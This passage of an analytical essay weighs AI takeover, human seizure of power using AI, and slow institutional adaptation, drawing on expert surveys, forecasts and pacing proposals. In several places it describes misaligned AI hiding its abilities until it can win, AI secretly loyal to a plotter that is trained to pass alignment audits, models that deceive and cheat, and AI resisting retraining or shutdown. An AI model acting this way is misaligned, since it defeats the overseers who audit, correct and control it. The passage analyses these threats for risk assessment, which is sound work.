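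If better institutions could prevent most takeovers, whether by misaligned AI or by people who control AI, reform would be a good remedy, but that wouldn't make slow adaptation the greatest danger. Apart from takeovers, the case for ranking slow adaptation first rests on harms such as unrepaired hospital software, accidental pandemics, and people losing their jobs and then their influence. These harms look more likely than either kind of takeover, and several have begun on a small scale. But most of them leave people able to notice the damage and try again, unless the damage includes their ability to do so.

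## How the dangers feed one another and how remedies trade one for another

The three dangers make one another more likely. A company that fears living under a rival's AI has a reason to shorten its safety tests, and shorter tests make misaligned AI more likely. A policy aimed at one danger therefore affects the others, and some of the best-known proposals reduce one danger by increasing another.

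### How one danger leads to another

Davidson argues that developers will race harder if human takeover is possible, because the winner could dominate everyone else. Suppose a developer and its rival are both close to superintelligence, and the rival will hurry whatever the developer does. If the developer also hurries, it has an 80% chance of finishing first, and whichever of them wins has a 20% chance of losing control of the AI, which would be a disaster for both (worth 0). If the developer instead spends two more months on safety, its own risk of losing control if it wins falls to 10%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 50%. In an ordinary market, where first place is worth 100 and second place 90, the extra two months are worth taking (81 against 78 on average). If the winner can rule the loser, so that second place is worth nothing, hurrying is much better (64 against 45).

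A developer with no wish to rule anybody may still refuse to pause because it fears that a rival wants to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Misaligned AI could also gain power by helping ambitious people, which Davidson compares to the conquistadors' strategy of divide and rule. An AI that seeks power alone has to hide its abilities until it can win, but one that works for a politician can use many of them openly because the result looks like ordinary politics. A person plotting to seize power with AI would weaken the defences against misaligned AI. To make an AI secretly loyal to him, he has to train it to conceal its aims and pass alignment audits, which are the skills a misaligned AI would need. He might also put one company's AI throughout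 the army, or carry out plans that his AI recommended and he doesn't fully understand.

Slow institutions make it easier for either misaligned AI or the people who control AI to take over. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares these institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a day to say hello. When AI companies issued urgent warnings in September 2026, they met political intransigence in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Eleven weeks later, there were still no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

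Bad institutions make both an AI takeover and a coup more likely, so evidence of one is evidence about the other. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each kind of takeover has a 5% chance if they are good and a 35% chance if they are bad. Someone who doesn't know which is true would put each at 20%. If a coup then succeeds, they should be 88% sure that institutions are bad and raise their estimate of an AI takeover to 31%.

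Finnveden argued that a successful coup is some evidence that the AI is aligned, because the AI handed power to its human partner. One reply drew the opposite conclusion, that a world that lets somebody take over the United States has probably neglected computer security and alignment audits too. Both inferences are reasonable, but Finnveden's is weak if the AI still found its human partner useful, since it would then have handed over power whatever its aims were.

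Solving intent alignment creates a danger that some people call the alignment trap. AI that reliably obeyed could free a future dictator from limits that past regimes faced. Stalin could never be sure which subordinates were loyal. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on informants who made mistakes or changed sides, and Soviet planners couldn't process all the information they needed. Obedient AI would also be easier to sell, so safety research could attract investment and speed up AI development. People who take the trap seriously have suggested keeping alignment methods secret, or slowing AI development instead of making AI safer.

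Alignment research can make human takeover more likely without doing harm on balance. Without that research, at least one company would probably keep building AI anyway, and the likely result is AI that nobody controls. Suppose that failed alignment leads to AI takeover half the time, which destroys 90% of the future's value, and that successful alignment leads to human takeover a quarter of the time, which destroys 40%. Raising the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 60% then raises the chance of human takeover from 12.5% to 15%, but the expected loss still falls from 27.5% to 24% of the future's value. Alignment research would do harm on balance only if human takeover were far more likely or far worse than assumed here, or if misaligned AI seldom took over.

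Some kinds of safety research are also more useful than others to people plotting to seize power. Better methods of making AI obey help a would-be dictator directly, and might persuade him that it is safe to try. Demonstrations that AI is dangerous give him nothing he can use and may deter him.

### Keeping the strongest AI in few hands

If governments let only a few closely watched projects build the strongest AI, the danger from careless developers would shrink. A single project would have no domestic competitors and fewer copies of its models to protect from theft. Davidson guesses that merging all development into one project would lower the risk from misaligned AI but raise the risk of human takeover. He therefore thinks people who fear dictators should be wary of opposing such a project, and people who fear misaligned AI should be wary of pushing for it. He thinks nobody should trust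 any single company or project this much.

The case for tight control is stronger if AI can design cheap weapons of mass destruction. In an online debate about concentrated power, one commenter argued that better defences alone aren't enough, because defenders would need an answer to every such weapon before the AI that could design it became widely available. One example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which could threaten everyone on Earth. Nuclear deterrence has depended on the number of nuclear powers staying small, and it wouldn't restrain thousands of groups that included terrorists. Governments could try to control the ingredients instead, but watching every laboratory might take more policing than restricting the AI.

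The commenter concluded that some concentration of power is necessary, and that the useful question is how to give more people a say over the few AI systems that exist. A legislature could vote on the AI's priorities, or the AI could consult digital proxies for every voter. Either would help only if the people running the project couldn't secretly give the AI different instructions. The commenter expected most of the coup risk to come from the project's early leaders, because they would be in charge before anyone had tested the new oversight.

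Tight control of AI by a single project lowers the risk from misaligned AI only if the project uses its freedom from competition to be careful. It may not be careful if it is racing a foreign project. And if it loses control of its AI, nobody else will have a system strong enough to contain the damage.

AI companies may be moving towards this arrangement without choosing it. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, but it also gives its maker exclusive access, which makes a coup easier. Amodei had warned in January that AI companies were the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, partly because they control large data centres and could influence hundreds of millions of users (Axios, *Behind the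 Curtain*, 2026). A company that withholds its best model, even for good reasons, therefore needs more outside supervision. Withholding also does little to prevent an AI takeover, since a misaligned model could begin one from inside the company.

### Spreading it widely

In *two ai futures to choose from*, Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future with a "Plural" one, and he wants the Plural one. In the Singleton future, the most trustworthy people happen to be the first to build a single, supremely powerful AI, and safety depends on how well they designed it. In the Plural future, almost everyone has powerful AI, and safety comes from billions of capable people and from many systems that check one another. Naam believes history favours only the Plural future.

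He describes a real weakness of the Singleton. Caution takes time, so the most trustworthy developer is not especially likely to win a race. Wide access would also make a coup harder, because the plotter's opponents would have good AI too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed a similar view on a podcast in August 2026. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that he criticised people so nervous about AI's risks that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety.

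Whether spreading AI makes people safer depends on how many get it and how often they can stop one another. Suppose each holder of powerful AI has a chance q of starting a catastrophe, either because the AI escapes or because the holder misuses it. A single holder faces nobody who can intervene, so the risk is q. With n holders, who between them stop a share s of the attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

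1 − (1 − q(1 − s))ⁿ.

If q is 1%, the results are:

| Holders | Others stop 95% of attempts | Others stop 99.9% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The single holder's risk is the same in both columns because nobody can stop that holder. Ten holders are safer than one in both columns, but a million are safe only if defence is nearly perfect. The million-holder case overstates the danger somewhat, because a person with one computer is easier to stop than a state with a data centre. Still, evidence that it would be safe to give strong AI to ten governments and companies isn't evidence that it would be safe to give it to everyone.

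Defenders may do badly even with good AI, because they have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one weakness and can keep his methods secret until he uses them. Some people might also, out of curiosity or as a joke, tell an AI to become independent. And wide access to AI might not keep power spread out. If whoever put the most resources into self-improving AI pulled ahead of everyone else, the least cautious developer would end up in control.

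The release of a powerful model also can't be reversed, because nobody can recall every copy. Someone who is unsure should therefore lean toward waiting, since they can still release the model later. But waiting may be just as hard to reverse if the model's owner uses the time to take control. A few months could be enough, as Cotra's account of a growing lead shows.

A compromise would be to release each model once defences exist against what it can do. If hospitals can detect and treat mirror life but nobody can stop insect-sized drones, people could safely have AI that can design mirror life but not AI that can design the drones. As defences improved, more capable models could be released. The delay before release has to be long enough for defenders to prepare but too short for the model's owner to exploit. If hospitals, banks and power companies need two years to prepare and an owner plotting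 to misuse the model needs only six months, no delay works, and someone has to supervise the owner until the release.

### Slowing everyone down

Slowing development could give people more time to solve alignment without first deciding who should have the strongest AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span.

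Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because trying to align the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study those behaviors. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles.

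| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's |
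| Speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

The speed limit is aimed at an intelligence explosion. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would allow about four large steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however quickly AI did the research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A two-week wait would hardly slow a company that takes four months to build a model, but it would triple the time for one that takes a week. Neither wait would fully limit the pace, because older models can carry on with the research,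 and a company might improve its AI in steps too small for the law to count.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay helped the company move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. That suggests companies can use extra time well. Better security also helps against human takeover, because it makes models harder for spies and plotters to tamper with.

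Slowing down also affects who is ahead. A speed limit that binds everyone could keep an intelligence explosion from turning a small lead into a decisive one. If only the leader slows down, its rivals catch up, which spreads power more evenly but may put a less careful company in front.

The same problem exists between countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A company that builds two generations of AI each year and waits 60 to 90 days after each could lose four to six months a year. If Chinese developers didn't wait, they might overtake it within two or three years. By nonplus's estimates, an autocracy winning the race is one of the most likely routes to rule by a few people, so slowing only the democracies could trade one danger for another.

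Amodei proposes limiting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The lead is large enough for one delay of a few months, but to repeat the delay every year and stay ahead, the United States would need controls that slowed China by about as much.

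Mowshowitz is less persuaded by Anthropic's reason for staying at the front, which is that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are inadequate, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees with the second point. Leading therefore adds only part of the benefit of good practices, while the extra speed affects everyone.

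### Whether slowing protects the leaders

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion and half at one with $100 million.

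Limiting the law to frontier companies would answer much of this complaint, but a new company would still face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. The limit would also exclude smaller models that people can download and customise. VandeHei and Allen note that these models have long worried safety advocates because few safeguards may survive customisation. Extending the law to them would close that gap but make Sacks's objection much stronger.

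People who want regulation worry about regulatory capture too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Under Amodei's plan, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and obeying the federal law wouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the reverse. But a law can protect the leading companies even if they proposed it sincerely, and Congress could remove both provisions before passing it.

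Companies could instead agree to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the retort that the companies should stop pretending antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Sacks argues that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He also says that developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

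Sacks is right about a company acting alone, as Anthropic's 14-day wait shows. But each of the two developers in the example might be willing to slow down only if the other did, and that takes an agreement or a law. How much an agreement resembles a cartel depends on what it covers. Sharing accident reports would hardly restrict competition, but agreeing on release dates would let a few executives protect their profits and decide how soon everyone else got better AI. A law would take that decision away from them but give officials more power, and nonplus considers heads of government the greater danger.

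OpenAI's own proposal contains the same conflict. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warn that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. Under their plan, companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Somebody would have to set the thresholds, judge the proof and stop any company that failed, and would therefore have great influence over which companies led.

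### Whether preventing coups makes AI takeover likelier

Each of these remedies changes who holds power, and each can make human takeover less likely but AI takeover more likely, or the reverse. Davidson thinks work against human takeover doesn't usually make AI takeover more likely. If nobody can use AI to seize power, developers have less reason to race and misaligned AI has fewer people to exploit.

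He also goes through particular measures, which form the first five rows of this table. The other three are harder cases for his claim.

| Measure against human takeover | Likely effect on AI takeover | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Lowers it | Auditors can also find aims that arose by accident |
| Security against tampering | Lowers it | A misaligned AI finds it harder to pass its aims to its successors |
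| Guardrails and monitoring | Lower it | They restrict harmful actions whoever wants them |
| Clear rules for military and government AI | Lower it | They leave less room for a general or an AI to exploit |
| Transparency about AI capabilities and computing power | Probably lowers it | The exception is if secrecy would have let an unusually careful company win |
| Several equal projects instead of one | May raise it | The projects may race |
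| Open release of the strongest models | May raise it | More people can lose control, and nobody can recall the models |
| Training AI to refuse its owner | Unclear | It may also refuse correction |

Davidson's claim holds up well for the measures he lists, because they let people see or restrict what AI does, whoever is behind it. The claim is weaker for measures that change how many people control AI. He concedes this about a central project, and the same reasoning applies to open release. Most measures may help against both dangers, but choosing wrongly between one project and many could do more harm than several good audits could undo.

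Someone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover should oppose a measure that lowers the chance of human takeover by two percentage points but raises the chance of AI takeover by 0.3 points. To them, the two-point reduction is only as good as a 0.2-point reduction in the chance of AI takeover, so even this small side effect outweighs it.

Such a person may also hope that a dictator would end the race between developers, but other countries could keep racing. Finnveden replied that a country with a big lead could probably stop them too, though not if the international race was tight. The hope therefore depends on the dictator's country being far ahead and on his AI having really obeyed him during the coup.

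### Measures that could help against all three

Some measures could reduce all three dangers. Developers could train AI to obey the law instead of its owner. Such an AI would refuse to help with a coup, and it wouldn't hack or steal for its own purposes. If the law required human approval for certain decisions, the AI would also keep people involved in those decisions where competition might otherwise push them out.

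The main doubt is whether training can make an AI obey the law without also making it resist correction. An AI that refuses its owner's illegal orders has to judge what the law means. If it judges badly, or has hidden aims, it might treat an attempt to retrain it as an illegal order. Developers could make an exception for retraining and shutdown, but a plotter could then use retraining to remove the AI's objections. To prevent this, someone other than the owner would have to approve such changes. Slow lawmaking also limits this remedy, because an AI that obeys the law perfectly can still do harm that the law doesn't yet forbid.

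Outside audits could reveal that a model is misaligned or secretly loyal to someone, or that a company increasingly depends on decisions no human checks. Amodei's model for these audits is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's staff. American supervisors had offices inside the largest banks before the 2008 crisis and didn't prevent it, so the precedent is only partly encouraging. Auditors can get too close to the people they watch, or see a problem and lack the power to stop it. AI auditors may also miss the problem. METR doubts that current methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment. Giving auditors the power to block training would make audits more effective, but also more tempting for a government to misuse.

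Shared access to strong models could let courts, legislatures and rival companies check whoever built them. Defenders could find weaknesses before attackers did, and citizens' groups could get advice that didn't come from the government. But every new user adds to the risk of theft or misuse, and some developers already doubt that they can release their best models safely. Developers could first give access to auditors and a legislature's own technical staff, who would use the models on secure computers and be unable to copy them. A few dozen people with that access could check a company's claims about its AI, but hospitals and small businesses wouldn't get the protection that wider access would give them.

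## What experts, forecasters and AI leaders rank highest

Some remedies reduce one danger but increase another, so choosing between them requires some idea of how likely each danger is. Nobody can measure that, so people rely on expert judgement. Most surveys use categories that only partly match misaligned AI, concentrated control and slow institutions. The closest match is a 2026 study that gave each of the three its own category.

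### A near tie among 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

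For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how bad they expected it to get by September 2030. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

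| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts | Experts claiming knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Governance failure | About 14% | 5–10% | 155 |

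Two rows include figures calculated from the published results. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic efforts would lower the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. They give a single range, 14–17%, for governance failure and competitive dynamics. *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), a trade-press article on the study from PPC Land, gives 14% for governance failure alone. With pragmatic efforts, that figure should lie between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and the only five that stayed above 10% were other risks.

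Power centralization ranks one point ahead of misalignment, with governance failure third. That lead is small compared with the 95% interval for power centralization, 12.1% to 24.8%, which shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. The interval isn't a range for the true risk, because a larger panel could agree more closely and still be wrong.

The averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. If half of a panel gave misalignment a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other half gave it 32%, the average would be 17%, a figure no panelist gave. Experts differed most over the chance of catastrophe, especially for dangers with no track record, such as misalignment and power centralization. One panelist wrote that AI tools aren't yet advanced enough to create goals of their own. Another expected AI by 2030 to complete, unaided, engineering tasks that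 take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought this would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure.

### What the categories mix together

The category that covers concentrated power is called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert could rate it highly because they expect AI companies to grow very rich at everyone else's expense, without expecting anybody to seize a country. The financial threshold of $100 billion makes this easier, because it is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. One panelist pointed out that the ten largest companies make up about 38% of the S&P 500 stock index, which is evidence of concentrated wealth but not that a coup is likely.

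Misaligned AI falls under at least two categories. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as deception and hacking, whether the cause is a criminal, an accident or an AI with goals of its own. The chance of a catastrophe from misalignment or dangerous capabilities is 21.5% if every misalignment catastrophe also counts as a dangerous capabilities one, and 38.5% if the two never coincide. Similarly, a coup with autonomous weapons could count as power centralization or as an attack with weapons, and the chance of a catastrophe in either category is between 21% and 39%. Either misaligned AI or concentrated control can therefore rank first, depending on which categories a reader merges.

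Governance failure, meaning oversight that doesn't keep pace with AI, is close to adaptation failure. But some harm from slow adaptation belongs under other headings, such as unemployment and loss of human agency. An expert who thinks weak oversight would let somebody take over may also have counted that takeover as a governance failure.

The experts expected pragmatic efforts to remove almost half of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment (8 of 17 percentage points), but under two-fifths of the chance from power centralization (7 of 18). One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of its own work, suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections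 as well as guardrails on models. This evidence is thin because the researchers deliberately didn't specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined a different package.

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Power centralization came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8%, and misalignment was not in the top five. This supports putting concentrated power ahead, but only until 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 can consider an AI takeover the worst danger and still leave it off a five-year list, whereas AI companies are already gathering wealth and influence.

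The panel may also be too pessimistic about all the risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry more than other experts do. They add that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do, who have a record of accurate predictions.

### Forecasts of mass death and failing democracies

A second panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), provides a check on the first. It regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

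One LEAP question concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. For the years up to 2031, the experts' figure was at most 25%. Yet the Delphi panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. They surely aren't independent, and the Delphi definition also includes harm to privacy and democracy, which LEAP's question leaves out. Even so, the LEAP forecasts suggest that the Delphi probabilities are too high, though the order of the risks might still be right.

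LEAP also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people alive (over 800 million) within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

| By the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
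|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the same experts estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

The question closest to concentrated power was about democracy. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and the other two, China and Russia, are authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight will have turned authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will have. Forecasters who expected more backsliding thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

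The 25% and 5% figures don't show that dictatorship is the bigger danger, because they cover different dates and outcomes. If Italy and Canada became authoritarian, that would meet the dictatorship condition, even if voters restored democracy in both countries ten years later. A coup in the United States alone wouldn't meet it, although taking over the leading AI country first might be the best route to ruling the world. The mass-death question is also a poor measure of the danger from misaligned AI. It includes pandemics and wars that people start with obedient AI, and leaves out an AI takeover that spares almost everyone.

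Comparing the two requires an estimate of how often each event leads to the disaster that matters. If one wave of backsliding in ten ended in permanent rule by a few people over everyone, the 25% would become 2.5%, and if one in a hundred did, it would become 0.25%. If misaligned AI caused half of the mass-death catastrophes, the chance of one would be 2.5% by 2050. Under these assumptions, the two dangers could be equally likely or differ by a factor of ten, depending on how often backsliding leads to permanent rule, which LEAP didn't cover.

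Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They treated slow adaptation as a cause of catastrophe rather than an alternative to the other causes. Some expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count toward the forecast because both models had already been released, but it shows that a government can intervene within days when it has the legal power.

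### Specialists and other AI researchers

Specialists disagreed about which AI disaster to expect well before there was a separate literature on power concentration. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) collected answers from 75 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were to be the cause.

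Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In the first, a single hostile system quickly became capable of dominating the world. In the second, many systems learned to seek influence and eventually shut people out. In the third, AI pursued targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, so people slowly lost some of their influence. The other two scenarios were war and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

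The median researcher gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total, although the medians for the separate scenarios add up to 37.5% at most. Both results can be right because the median researcher changes from one question to the next. Ranking groups of scenarios by adding up published medians can therefore give the wrong order. Rule by a few people wasn't a separate option, so researchers who feared it had to put it under misuse or "other".

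These specialists also reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more. Sixty-nine percent had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since entering the field.

Most people who work on AI think about other things. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed survey replies they had collected from 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers into topics, sometimes putting one answer under two or three.

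| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Regulation | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The three dangers are almost level here too, but near the bottom of the table. The near-tie depends on which topics are counted together. Adding existential risk to alignment would raise misaligned AI to as much as 7.4%, and adding the 2.1% who complained about big technology companies would raise concentrated power to as much as 6.0%. The topic of regulation is a poor measure of slow institutions because it includes people who fear too much regulation.

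O'Donovan and colleagues read the results as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. The answers are a fair description of what researchers have on their minds, but they aren't estimates of expected harm. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone might still answer "misinformation" because they see it every day. The survey also came before agents began breaking into other companies' systems, and fewer than 8% of the people invited took part.

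Among researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't consider it inevitable. Much of the disagreement about which danger is greatest may therefore come from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

### Putting estimates on the same footing

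Estimates of these dangers usually rest on different assumptions. LEAP's higher figures assume rapid progress, while the 2020 survey's figures assume that a catastrophe has already happened. nonplus's 23% for control by fewer than 25 people assumes superintelligence and solved alignment. Comparing an overall estimate with one of these means first dividing it by the probability that the assumption holds. For example, if the overall chance of an AI takeover is 10%, the chance of superintelligence is 70%, and a takeover can't happen without superintelligence, then the chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives is about 14%.

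*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry for a 2023 essay contest, starts from public forecasts that imply a 17% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100. Dividing by a 65% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 gives a 26% chance of catastrophe if that technology arrives. The essay then splits the 26% by cause and permanence using its own guesses, so the results depend heavily on these steps.

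| | People lose control of AI | Other AI-related causes |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Permanent catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% |

Other causes, mainly nuclear war and engineered pandemics made worse by AI, are almost twice as likely as loss of control to produce a catastrophe. The two are about equally likely to produce a permanent one because the essay treats only about 36% of catastrophes from other causes as unrecoverable, against 63% for loss of control. If that 36% were 20%, the lowest value in the essay for any scenario of this kind, the chance of a permanent catastrophe from other causes would be 3.4%, clearly lower than the chance of one from loss of control. The essay uses single guesses without ranges, so its similar totals are weak evidence that the dangers are equal.

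The same approach can turn the 23% into a test of anyone's own beliefs. Let f be the chance that developers fail to solve alignment, given that superintelligence arrives. If failure always leads to an AI takeover, then

- the chance of an AI takeover is f, and
- the chance of control by a few people is 0.23 × (1 − f).

AI takeover and control by a few people are equally likely when the chance that alignment fails (f) is 0.23 / 1.23, or about 19%. If the chance is higher than that, AI takeover is more likely. At 40%, for example, it is almost three times as likely as control by a few people (40% against 14%). At 10%, control by a few people is about twice as likely as AI takeover (21% against 10%).

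To compare expected harm instead of likelihood, let s be how bad control by a few people is relative to an AI takeover, and t the chance that failed alignment leads to one. The expected harms are equal when

f = 0.23s / (t + 0.23s).

| Control by a few people, compared with AI takeover | Failed alignment leads to AI takeover | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | Always | 19% |
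| Half as bad | Always | 10% |
| A tenth as bad | Always | 2% |
| Twice as bad | Always | 32% |
| Equally bad | Half the time | 32% |
| Half as bad | Half the time | 19% |

People can therefore share much of the same evidence and still rank the dangers differently. MIRI's leaders put the chance of failure far above every threshold in the table, so no plausible view about dictators would change their ranking. Someone who puts it at 15% falls between the thresholds. They should rank concentrated control first if they think it is as bad as AI takeover, and misaligned AI first if they think concentrated control is half as bad. For them, learning more about what a human ruler would do could matter as much as learning more about alignment.

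The calculation leaves out coups that happen before superintelligence, using AI that is obedient enough to carry them out. Including those coups, or counting an oligarchy of a few thousand people, which nonplus's limit of 25 excludes, would raise the estimated probability of concentrated control and the break-even chance. If the broader definition raised the 23% to 40%, the first row of the table would become 29%.

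It also treats the 23% as fixed, although the things that make alignment fail could also make a power grab more likely. A world that solves alignment only just in time, during a race, probably has weaker checks on its leaders than one that solves it without that pressure. A human ruler might also later lose control of his AI, so one future could involve both dangers.

The biggest omission is slow institutions. If misaligned AI and concentrated control each have about a 19% chance of leading to a takeover, there is a 63% chance that neither does. If either kind of takeover would destroy all of the future's value, slow institutions would do as much expected harm as either one if they reduced the value of the remaining futures by an average of 30%. Unrepaired software and late laws would be unlikely to do that much harm, but a permanent decline in which most people lose their say could. Whether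 adaptation failure is a comparable danger therefore depends mostly on how likely that decline is and how bad it would be for people who might still be comfortable.

### What AI leaders fear, and what they stand to gain

People who run AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, but they profit more from some answers than others. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Sam Altman described three frightening possibilities. An enemy might get superintelligence first and attack before others could defend themselves. An AI might resist being switched off. Or AI might become so embedded in society, and so hard to understand, that people simply followed it and the world moved in a strange direction without anyone meaning harm.

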